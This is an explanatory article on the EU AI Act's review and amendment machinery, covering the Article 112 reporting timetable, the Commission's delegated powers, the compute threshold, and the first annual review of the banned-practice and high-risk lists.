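# Evaluation, review and amendment provisions of the EU AI Act

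## What the Commission must review, and when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages up to August 2028. Because its drafters expected the technology to change quickly, the Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to keep reviewing the law and to report on it at fixed dates. Article 112 contains most of these requirements.

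The EU has already amended the Act once. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It did not change Article 112, but it changed much of what the Commission will review.

### How the EU makes a law, and who enforces this one

The EU normally makes laws through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a text and both the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must agree to it. The Omnibus followed this procedure. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. A law can also give the Commission a limited power to adjust its non-essential parts by a "delegated act", which Parliament or the Council can block.

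National authorities do much of the enforcement. Each Member State must name at least one market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify those systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. An AI Board of Member State representatives advises on how to apply the Act.

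### The four risk classes

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 5 bans the practices in the highest risk category. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

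Next are high-risk systems, which must meet requirements on matters such as risk management and data quality before companies may sell them. Below them are systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or labeling a deepfake. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the Act leaves them largely unregulated.

A system can become high-risk by two routes. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, it is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is already covered by EU product-safety law and needs an outside assessment. The high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, but mainly through the sector's own law to those in Section B, which include aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery.

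The other route is Article 6(2) and Annex III, which covers stand-alone uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area heading lists specific use cases, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters. To be high-risk under this route, a system must match a use case, not just a heading. The Commission reviews the use cases every year but the headings only every four years.

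### Review clauses and sunset clauses

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review Clauses in EU Legislation* (2018) uses "review clauses" to cover review, evaluation and reporting provisions in EU acts. These clauses are common enough that the Service's *Scrutiny Toolbox* includes rolling check-lists of them. A review clause requires an authority to evaluate a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the authority finds. A sunset clause makes the law, or a power within it, lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it.

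Article 112 contains only review clauses, so the Act would remain in force unchanged even if the Commission missed every deadline in the article. The closest thing to a sunset clause elsewhere in the Act is the five-year limit on the Commission's delegated powers, which renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### The timetable

The table sets out the duties in the order in which they fall due, from the text in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

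| Paragraph | What the Commission must examine | First due | How often | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112(1) | Banned practices (Article 5) and the Annex III list | Yearly from entry into force on 1 August 2024 | Every year while the delegated powers last | Parliament and Council |
| 112(2) | Annex III area headings, Article 50 transparency list, supervision and governance | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Parliament and Council |
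| 112(5) | Powers and resources of the AI Office | 2 August 2028 | Once | Parliament and Council |
| 112(6) | Progress on energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Parliament and Council; public |
| 112(7) | Voluntary codes of conduct | 2 August 2028 | Every three years | No recipient named |
| 112(3) | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement | 2 August 2029 | Every four years | Parliament and Council; public |
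| 112(13) | Enforcement of the Act | 2 August 2031 | Once | Parliament, Council, and European Economic and Social Committee |

Only the annual review under paragraph 1 has produced a report so far. Its end date depends on Article 97, which gave the Commission most of its delegated powers for five years from 1 August 2024. If those powers are extended in 2029, the natural reading is that the annual review continues too, so it has no fixed final year.

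The "once a year" requirement has proved flexible in practice. The Commission consulted Member States and the public between May and July 2025, but its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026, almost twenty-two months after the Act entered into force. The report was slow, but it is hard to call it legally late because paragraph 1 sets no deadline for submitting the findings. In the report, the Commission described the next assessment as due in 2026.

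Four duties then fall due on 2 August 2028. The broadest, in paragraph 2, covers whether Annex III needs wider or additional area headings, whether Article 50 should cover more kinds of system, and whether the supervision and governance arrangements need strengthening. Paragraph 4 requires the paragraph 2 reports to pay specific attention to four subjects: the money, equipment and staff of the national authorities; the penalties Member States have imposed; the technical standards adopted in support of the Act; and the number of companies entering the market, including how many are small or medium-sized.

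The European standards bodies are behind schedule on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that give a company a presumption of compliance if it follows them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

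Paragraph 5 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office once. It must judge whether the office, which is part of the Commission, has enough powers and resources, and whether an upgrade is necessary. The Omnibus expanded the powers to be evaluated. It gave the office exclusive supervision of many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It also added powers to inspect and fine. By August 2028 the office will have held these powers for about two years.

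Paragraph 6 is narrower and concerns standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy. The Commission must consider whether further measures are necessary, including binding ones. The European Parliamentary Research Service noted that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so it may have little progress to describe. Paragraph 7 deals with voluntary codes of conduct, through which companies apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. It requires the Commission to evaluate these codes but not to report to anyone.

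The general report due by 2 August 2029 most resembles a full evaluation of the law. It must assess the structure of enforcement and the possible need for a "Union agency", a separate EU body that would take on work now split between the national authorities and the AI Office. Paragraph 13 requires the Commission to examine the same question again two years later, in an assessment of enforcement that must take into account "the first years of application". The repetition makes sense if 2029 is too early for a confident answer. This is more likely now than when the drafters chose the dates, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I without moving any review.

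### Where the evidence comes from

Under paragraph 8, the AI Board, the Member States and the national authorities must give the Commission the information it requests "without undue delay". Companies are not on that list, so to get information about them the Commission has to rely on consultation, its other powers, or what national authorities have learnt from them. Paragraph 9 requires the Commission to take into account the positions and findings of the Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", which can include academic work and civil society. The Commission does not have to follow these positions and findings.

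Paragraph 11 requires the AI Office to "undertake to develop an objective and participative methodology" for judging levels of risk and for deciding whether new systems belong in Annex III, in Article 5 or under Article 50. For the first annual review, the Office questioned Member States at four meetings of AI Board subgroups in May and June 2025. The Commission ran a public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, which drew 547 responses, and reviewed incident databases, chiefly one that the OECD compiles largely from media coverage. The Commission applied this method to the banned practices and the Annex III use cases, but not to the area headings, since it has until 2028 to review those.

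All three paragraphs apply to the reviews in paragraphs 1 to 7. They do not cover the 2031 enforcement assessment, perhaps only because paragraph 13 comes at the end of the article. Read literally, though, paragraph 8 does not require Member States to answer questions for that assessment.

### What follows from a review

Paragraph 10 requires the Commission to propose amendments only "if necessary", with particular regard to developments in technology, effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and the progress of the information society. The 2029 and 2031 reports must come with a proposal only "where appropriate". Both phrases leave the judgment to the Commission, and Parliament and the Council must still agree to any proposal. The Commission can change the Annex III use cases by delegated act, which is a shorter procedure.

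Paragraph 12 limits the content of a change rather than the decision to make one. Any amendment or Commission measure that affects the product laws in Section B of Annex I must respect each sector's particular features and its existing authorities and assessment procedures. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B, so this protection now covers it too.

### The reports that feed the reviews

Routine reports under other articles should give the Commission much of the information it will need in 2028 and 2029. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, listed 88 tasks for the national level, eight of which are for evaluating the law after the fact, and worked out when each would first be due. The Omnibus did not change these reporting duties, but it moved some of the dates they depend on.

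Under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 70*, Member States had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025, and must report every two years after that, on their authorities' financial and human resources and whether these are adequate. These reports bear directly on the first of the four subjects in Article 112(4). The Commission passes the information to the AI Board, which may make recommendations. Under Article 70(3), each state must also check its authorities' needs every year.

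Member States' annual reports under Article 99(11) provide information for the second item, penalties. These reports cover fines issued and any related court cases, and Zenner dates the first to 2 August 2026. Under Article 74(2), market surveillance authorities report to the Commission each year on any use of banned practices and the action they took. They also pass on anything of interest to competition authorities. Zenner dates the start of this reporting to 2 August 2027.

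Two reports concern biometric identification. The Act bans the police from using "real-time" remote identification in public places, such as matching faces on live street cameras against a watchlist, except in narrow cases that a Member State may choose to allow. Article 5(6) requires annual reports to the Commission on such use, and Zenner dates the first to 2 February 2026. Article 26(10) requires those who use systems that identify people from recorded footage to report annually to national authorities. That duty is part of the high-risk rules, so it now starts in December 2027 rather than August 2026, the date Zenner gave.

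The sandbox reports may be the most useful for revising the Act. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Article 57(16) requires annual reports on results, incidents and lessons, including, where relevant, recommendations on revising the Act. The authorities must publish the reports or abstracts of them. The Omnibus gave Member States until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year after the original deadline. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will produce its first annual report around August 2028, when the Commission's own reports are due.

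### Whether Member States have kept to the dates

Member States have a poor record so far on the step that comes before any reporting, which was to have their authorities in place by 2 August 2025. Five days before the deadline, *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was urging governments to hurry and had sent them a detailed template for assessing whether their authorities were adequate. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most Member States were behind schedule a week before the deadline and that many had not announced their choice of authorities. After the deadline, according to Dataconomy, a Commission official confirmed that some notifications had arrived but that most states had missed the date.

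In May 2026 the European Commission wrote that national authorities were "still in the process of being designated". The recitals of the Omnibus list the delay in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

It is less clear whether the resource reports arrived. Under Article 70(6), they go to the Commission and the AI Board, but nobody is required to publish them. It is also hard to see how a government that had not yet chosen an authority could have reported meaningfully on its staff. It is equally unclear which states sent the first biometric reports or notices of fines. The market surveillance reports are not due until August 2027.

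## What the Commission can change by itself, and what needs new legislation

When a review reveals a gap in the Act, the Commission can propose a new law or, for some parts of the Act, adopt a delegated act. Whether it can adopt a delegated act depends on the provision that needs changing, however urgent the problem is.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the legal basis for delegated acts. The law that delegates the power must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation, and the legislators must settle the law's essential elements themselves. The Treaty does not define "essential", so the Court of Justice has set the boundary. In Parliament v Council, a 2012 judgment on surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court held that provisions requiring political choices belong to the legislature, and that a serious enough interference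 with fundamental rights also requires the legislature's involvement. Much of the AI Act concerns fundamental rights, which is a reason not to let the Commission change the Act's main categories by itself.

Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying the law without changing its text. The Omnibus removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt them, two concerning codes of practice and one concerning a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

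### How Parliament and the Council keep control

Article 97 of the Act sets out the controls on delegated acts. Its current wording is in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Each power to adopt these acts lasts five years and renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke any of these powers individually at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

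A delegated act can enter into force only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months of being notified by the Commission. Either can extend this period by another three months. The act can enter into force sooner if both confirm that they will not object. Under Article 290, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object or to revoke the delegation, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither institution can amend the act, so they must accept or block the whole text.

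Since the Omnibus, the powers have been subject to two separate five-year periods. The dates below are calculated from those periods and could be a day off, depending on how the days are counted.

| Step | Older powers | Powers added by the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Period starts | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Commission reports on the delegation by | About 1 November 2028 | About 27 October 2030 |
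| Last chance to oppose renewal | About 1 May 2029 | About 27 April 2031 |
| First period ends | About 1 August 2029 | About 27 July 2031 |

The annual review also depends on the 2029 date. If neither Parliament nor the Council opposes renewal, it should continue with the older powers until 2034. If either does, any later change to the Annex III use cases will need legislation. The yearly check on banned practices would also stop, although the Commission never had the power to change the bans by delegated act. The four-yearly reviews would continue.

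Parliament and the Council must decide on renewal about three months before the Commission's general evaluation of the Act is due. By then they should have the narrower reports of August 2028 and the Commission's report on the delegation, but they may not have the general evaluation, which is the fullest assessment of whether the law works.

The second delegation period also creates a small drafting problem, because Article 112(1) ties the annual review to "the period of the delegation of power" as if there were only one. If the older powers lapsed in 2029, someone could argue that the review should continue until 2031. That argument seems weak, because the newer powers do not concern the two lists under annual review.

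### The fourteen powers

Article 97 now covers fourteen powers. Most concern paperwork and procedure, but a few affect which systems and models face the Act's heavier duties.

| Provision | What the Commission can change | Main condition or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2(13), new | Which high-risk duties to limit for AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Product law gives equal or higher protection; acts due by 2 August 2027 |
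| 6(6) | Add or modify conditions that exempt an Annex III system from high-risk status | Concrete and reliable evidence of systems without significant risk |
| 6(7) | Delete such conditions | Concrete and reliable evidence that this is necessary to maintain protection |
| 7(1) | Add or modify Annex III use cases | Existing area, and risk at least equal to that of listed uses |
| 7(3) | Remove Annex III use cases | No significant risk left, and no loss of overall protection |
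| 11(3) | Annex IV, on technical documentation for high-risk systems | Technical progress |
| 30(2), new | Annex XIV, the codes describing what certification bodies can assess | Technical progress or new scientific evidence |
| 43(5) | Annexes VI and VII, on conformity assessment procedures | Technical progress |
| 43(6) | Require outside assessment for uses in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III | Effect on risk, and capacity of certification bodies |
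| 47(5) | Annex V, on the declaration of conformity | Technical progress |
| 51(3) | Thresholds, benchmarks and indicators for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Keep pace with the state of the art |
| 52(4) | Annex XIII, the criteria for designating such models | Specify and update the criteria |
| 53(5) | Methods for measuring and calculating what model providers document, such as energy use | Comparable and verifiable documentation |
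| 53(6) | Annexes XI and XII, on documentation for general-purpose models | Technological developments |

Under Article 6, a system that matches an Annex III use case is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The article lets the Commission change these conditions if the change does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission cannot change the rule that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

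Providers of most Annex III systems will check their own compliance, and only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven Annex III areas, which could be expensive for companies even if no use cases are added.

The new power in Article 2(13) addresses overlaps with product law. A manufacturer of AI-based medical equipment, for instance, may face similar risk-management duties under the AI Act and the medical devices rules. The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product law protects people at least as well, but it must specify the systems, the duties and the conditions. It must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules apply to such products. If it adopts one on that day and Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, the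 act would enter into force around February 2028, and manufacturers would have about six months to adjust.

Article 30(2) gives the Commission a narrower power, which is to add codes to Annex XIV as technology changes. These codes show which kinds of AI a certification body is competent to assess, and one of them covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. Adding a code does not make any system high-risk.

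The Omnibus created a third delegated power outside the AI Act. The Commission must adopt a delegated act adding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match the AI Act's high-risk rules. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object, extendable by two, instead of the three months, extendable by three, that they have under the AI Act.

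### How the Commission can change Annex III

Article 7 sets two tests for adding a use case. The system must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of systems already on the list. In its first annual review, the European Commission took this to mean that novelty or public concern is not enough without a demonstrable and comparable risk. AI cameras that detect traffic offences, for example, belong to the law enforcement area, but the Commission judged them less risky than the listed uses, mainly because they typically deal with administrative rather than criminal offences.

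Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for comparing risks:

- the system's intended purpose;
- how widely people use it or are likely to use it;
- the nature and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive personal data;
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it;
- harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about harm, as shown for example by reports to national authorities;
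- the potential scale of harm, including to many people or to a particular group;
- how far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out;
- imbalances of power and the vulnerability of those affected;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
- the likely benefits of the system;
- how well existing EU law already provides redress and prevents the risk.

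The Act sets no weights or minimum scores for these criteria. The Commission must consider them all, but it claims "a certain margin of discretion" in the overall judgment. The result is therefore hard to predict from the criteria alone, and probably hard to challenge in court if the Commission has documented its reasoning.

Removing a use case from Annex III is harder. Under Article 7(3), the system must no longer pose any significant risk, and the deletion must not reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights under EU law. A use would therefore stay on the list if its risk were still significant, even if every other use in Annex III were riskier.

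It is less clear which test applies when the Commission rewrites a use case. The annual review places modifications under Article 7(1), as the Act does, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, place amendment alongside removal under Article 7(3). The difference matters if a modification narrows a use case, since rewording an entry to exclude half the systems it covers is close to a removal. The stricter test in Article 7(3) seems more appropriate there, even though the text of Article 7 points to Article 7(1).

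### An example: software that screens tenants

Some landlords and letting agents use AI to rank rental applicants. In the consultation for the first annual review, stakeholders complained that Annex III did not clearly cover this. The nearest use case is assessing a person's creditworthiness, in area 5 (essential private and public services).

Before amending anything, the Commission would have to establish what the high-risk category does not already cover. According to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the draft guidelines treat housing as an essential service when they explain the credit-check use case. Software that assesses whether an applicant can afford the rent may therefore already be high-risk. Software that predicts whether someone will be a noisy neighbour, or scores them on past disputes with landlords, probably is not. The guidelines could clarify the status of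 software that checks affordability, but they are not binding and cannot add the other kinds to the high-risk category.

Tenant screening should easily pass the area test, because renting a home fits under access to essential private services. For the risk test, the Commission would compare it with uses such as credit scoring. Several criteria favour listing it. Applicants need somewhere to live and often cannot refuse the screening, landlords have more power than they do, and someone else may have moved in by the time a complaint succeeds. Existing law weighs somewhat against listing, because EU rules already restrict certain automated decisions and prohibit racial discrimination in housing. The Commission would also need evidence on how many landlords use such software and whom it has harmed. It has promised to collect data on area 5, and could get some from national authorities, complaints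 and incident databases.

If the evidence were strong enough, the Commission would draft a delegated act adding a use case, consult experts from the Member States and normally publish the draft for four weeks of public feedback. If it then adopted the act and notified Parliament and the Council on 1 March 2027, and neither objected, the act could enter into force in early June. That date would move to early September if either institution extended the objection period. The duties would start on 2 December 2027 with the rest of the Annex III rules.

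Many existing products would still fall outside the high-risk rules, because a private company's system already on the market before that date becomes subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption for low-risk systems would help providers less, because ranking applicants by personal characteristics normally involves profiling.

### What only legislation can change

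The Commission cannot use a delegated act to add, remove or reword a banned practice in Article 5. It acknowledged this in its annual review, and the ninth ban came through the Omnibus. The Commission also cannot change the area headings in Annex III. If a harmful use falls outside all eight areas, the Commission cannot add it to the Annex by itself, however strong the evidence.

The Commission cannot change Annex I or the application dates in Article 113 by itself, so moving machinery to Section B of Annex I and postponing the high-risk rules both required new legislation. Article 97 also gives it no power to change the transparency duties in Article 50 or the maximum fines in Article 99.

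Some delegated powers come close to these limits. The Commission cannot take medical devices out of Annex I, but under Article 2(13) it can relieve their makers of some duties. It cannot delete an area heading, but it could change the Article 6 exemption so that fewer systems in every area count as high-risk. In both cases the main safeguard is that overall protection must not fall, and the Commission is the first to judge whether this condition is met.

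### The compute threshold, and whether the Commission has used its powers

There is no public sign that the Commission had adopted a delegated act under the AI Act, or published a draft, by early December 2026. The obvious candidate for amendment was the compute threshold in Article 51. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of such models have extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

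The threshold only creates a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would no longer be classified automatically, but the Commission could still designate it individually.

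Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reads this as a statutory duty to update them when necessary. There is no deadline, and "when necessary" leaves room for delay. It is also unclear whether an update should raise the thresholds, because cheaper computing means more models exceed them, or lower them, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

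Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in July 2025 that the Commission would brief Member States that September on an update to the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law. Euronews (2025) reported that when the Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the proposal left the "outdated" threshold in place. The Commission already had the power to change the threshold without the Omnibus.

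LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal list of priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold. But it and Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) both reported that the Commission had moved other items down the list, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models and the method for estimating energy consumption. These two items appear to correspond to the powers in Articles 52(4) and 53(5).

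Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) mentions a technological stocktaking and discussions of sandboxes and market surveillance at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, but no threshold proposal. The Commission could still be working on one internally.

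### How much power to delegate

The argument for giving the Commission wide powers is that AI changes faster than the EU legislates. The Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof" because it can adapt certain rules to new technology and risks. Bengio's support for revising the threshold fits this view, since a number chosen in 2023 can become a poor measure of danger within a couple of years. On this reasoning, it is hard to defend preventing the Commission from adding to the eight high-risk areas. If it found a serious harm outside them next year, it would have no quick way to make the use high-risk.

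The argument for narrow powers is that high-risk status imposes costs on companies and protects individuals, so elected legislators should decide who bears the costs and who is protected. Governments raised a related concern about the Commission's Omnibus proposal, under which the high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final date as a backstop. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*, reported that Member States found the proposal short on clear criteria, predictability and national involvement. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

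Changing the compute threshold is not a purely technical matter, because it affects which companies carry the heaviest duties for general-purpose models. But the threshold is better suited to delegation than a ban or a high-risk area heading, because the legislators have already decided that the most capable models need extra rules, and the Commission only has to keep the measure of capability up to date.

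Delegation has not been faster than legislation so far. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission was already planning to update the threshold four months before it proposed the Omnibus, but it has still not published a delegated act to do so.

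## The first annual review of the banned and high-risk lists

In the report on its first annual review, COM(2026) 234 of 20 May 2026, the Commission found one potential gap in the bans, which concerned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It left Annex III unchanged and placed ten other subjects under observation, mainly because most of the Act did not apply yet.

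### How the Commission tested the lists

For Annex III, the Commission used the tests in Article 7. The Act has no equivalent for the bans in Article 5, so the European Commission inferred one from the purpose of the existing bans. It considers a change to Article 5 only if both of these conditions hold:

- A new or emerging practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and the current bans do not cover it.
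- A regulatory gap remains despite other EU legislation.

The condition about other legislation is hard to meet, because the EU already regulates so much of what people do with AI. For example, one Member State suggested banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought EU cybersecurity and cybercrime law seemed to cover the risk, so it only kept the idea under observation. But the Commission accepts that a law with a different purpose may apply to a practice without dealing with it adequately.

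### What governments and the public answered

Most of the Member States present at the relevant AI Board meeting saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of Annex III, and seven confirmed that in writing. In both cases they mainly cited a lack of experience. When they discussed the bans in May 2025, these had applied for just over three months and nobody could enforce them yet. The governments were therefore saying that it was too early to judge the lists, which is weaker than endorsing them.

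Slightly more than 10% of the 547 consultation responses proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed changes to Annex III. Most respondents did not support removing anything from either list. However, the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, and many people may have skipped the review questions because the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules. The Commission did not publish how many people answered. Among those who did, the share who wanted changes could be much higher than 10% or 20%.

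Companies sent 150 of the responses, business or other associations 93, civil society organisations 56 and consumer organisations five. Companies that would bear the costs of a longer list have a reason not to ask for one. However, the Commission assessed the suggestions against its legal tests rather than treating the consultation as a vote.

### What the incident data can show

The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, covering January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half, such as copyright disputes and privacy violations, fell outside the Act or under other EU law. Another 10% or so mostly involved medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which Annex I addresses. The Commission also set aside hypothetical risks, along with deepfakes that lacked proper labels, since Article 50 deals with those.

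That left about 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, for closer examination. About two thirds of these were relevant to the bans and one third to the areas in Annex III. Many of the Annex III incidents matched existing use cases, such as software that scans CVs or an algorithm that flags people on housing benefit for possible fraud. A "considerable number" fell within an area but did not clearly match any use case. The Commission gave no exact proportions at this stage because the database's short summaries often lacked the detail needed to classify an incident.

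The Commission acknowledged that the data were incomplete and unverified, and that many incidents happened outside Europe. The monitor also relies on media coverage, so it captures some harms more than others. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but a person treated unfairly by debt-collection software may never learn that AI was involved. This is a problem when the Commission treats a lack of incidents as a sign of low risk, as it did for AI used for independent study.

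The data were also almost a year old when the report came out. This matters most for products that were spreading quickly, such as AI companions. The Commission noted their "increasing proliferation".

### The gap and the watch list

The Commission considered whether the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people already covered sexual deepfakes. It concluded that they did not, because an image generator does not manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. The victim of a fake nude picture may never come into contact with the system.

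*AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the Commission had already stated this view in a letter to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament. By then, lawmakers and governments were pushing for an explicit ban in the Omnibus, and they reached a political agreement on 7 May, thirteen days before the report. *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (digitalGOV, 2026), published on a Portuguese government portal, describes the report as referring to that agreement. However, the copy that the Commission sent to the Council does not mention the agreement and describes the Omnibus as still under negotiation.

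The Commission did not propose action on the remaining subjects, but intends to pay particular attention to them in later reviews.

| Subject | List concerned | Why the Commission held back |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Bans | Cybersecurity and cybercrime law seems to cover it |
| Emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration | Bans | Already high-risk; no evidence that this is insufficient |
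| Dark patterns and addictive design | Bans | Existing bans cover the worst cases; consumer and platform law may cover others |
| Scams and financial fraud | Bans | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Therapy and companion chatbots | Both | Other rules cover some of them; more evidence needed |
| Official permits, such as driving and firearms licences | Annex III | Scant evidence of high risk |
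| Essential services, including social housing, utilities and more types of insurance | Annex III | Guidelines may clarify some cases; data on harm needed |
| Debt collection and enforcement | Annex III | Extent of use and harm unclear |
| Critical infrastructure systems other than safety components | Annex III | Extent of use and harm unclear |
| Political disinformation | Annex III | Transparency, platform and political advertising rules cover part of it |

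The Commission's reasoning on emotion recognition is the least convincing. Some respondents wanted to ban it in migration, where it is currently only classified as high-risk. The Commission answered that there was no empirical evidence that high-risk status failed to protect people's rights. But the high-risk rules did not apply yet, so nobody could have produced that evidence. Because the Omnibus postponed those rules to December 2027, the evidence will probably not exist before 2028.

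### Why therapy chatbots are hard to classify

One Member State asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be high-risk, and the same concern came up repeatedly in the consultation. These products offer emotional support or mental health advice through conversation. Their treatment under EU law depends on what the developer claims about them and how they work:

- A chatbot marketed as a treatment for a specific condition is probably a medical device, which must meet the strict requirements of the Medical Devices Regulation.
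- A chatbot that manipulates users or exploits their vulnerabilities may fall under a ban if it causes significant harm.
- A chatbot that recognises emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, may be high-risk under the biometrics area of Annex III.
- Other chatbots mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, although data protection law and, for some services, platform law also apply.

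An app that promises "companionship", makes no medical claims and works only from typed text would usually have only the lighter duties, even if its users are as unwell as those of a chatbot that counts as a medical device. Warning users that they are talking to a machine gives them little protection if the machine then gives dangerous advice.

None of the eight areas in Annex III covers health or emotional wellbeing as such. The nearest is essential services, but its use cases mostly concern who gets a service, such as a benefit, a loan or health insurance, and on what terms, whereas a therapy chatbot provides the service itself. The Commission concluded that most of these chatbots match no listed use case, but it did not settle whether one of the eight areas could include them. If none can, classifying them as high-risk would require new legislation, which the Commission could propose before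 its 2028 review of the area headings.

The Commission also relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a safeguard. This became more plausible for the largest chatbot after the report, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. ChatGPT's provider must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors. A small companion app would not have that duty, even if it were more dangerous to each user.

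### Whether it was too early to amend the lists

The Commission and most of the governments that responded thought it was too early to amend the lists because the rules had not yet been tried out. This is reasonable if the question is how well the existing rules work, because nobody can tell whether the high-risk duties protect job applicants until employers and software companies have to follow them.

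This argument is less persuasive when the question is whether the Act covers a practice at all. Even without enforcement data, the Commission could compare the text of the bans with what the systems do and conclude that the bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

The opposing view is that known harms should not have to wait. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, points out that therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and remain outside the high-risk rules. He goes too far in saying they are "entirely" outside, because the Commission identified exceptions such as emotion recognition. But he is right to single out these products, because waiting will produce less of the missing evidence about them than about others. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, so the maker of a small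 therapy app will have no such duty even after the high-risk rules start to apply. The Commission would have to collect the evidence from other sources, such as health services, consumer groups or coroners.

The harm from waiting also differs between the lists. A ban can start to protect people within months, as the one on sexual deepfakes did, but a use case added to Annex III in May 2026 would have had no effect until December 2027 under the dates that Parliament and the Council were then finalising. The Commission therefore lost little by leaving debt collection or tenant screening for a later review, provided that it collects the data in the meantime. Delay could do more harm in the case of therapy chatbots, because they may need new legislation first.

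### Whether the report was late

Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had missed the review's deadline of August 2025, one year after the Act entered into force. In March 2026 the Commission was planning to finish in April, but it missed that date too.

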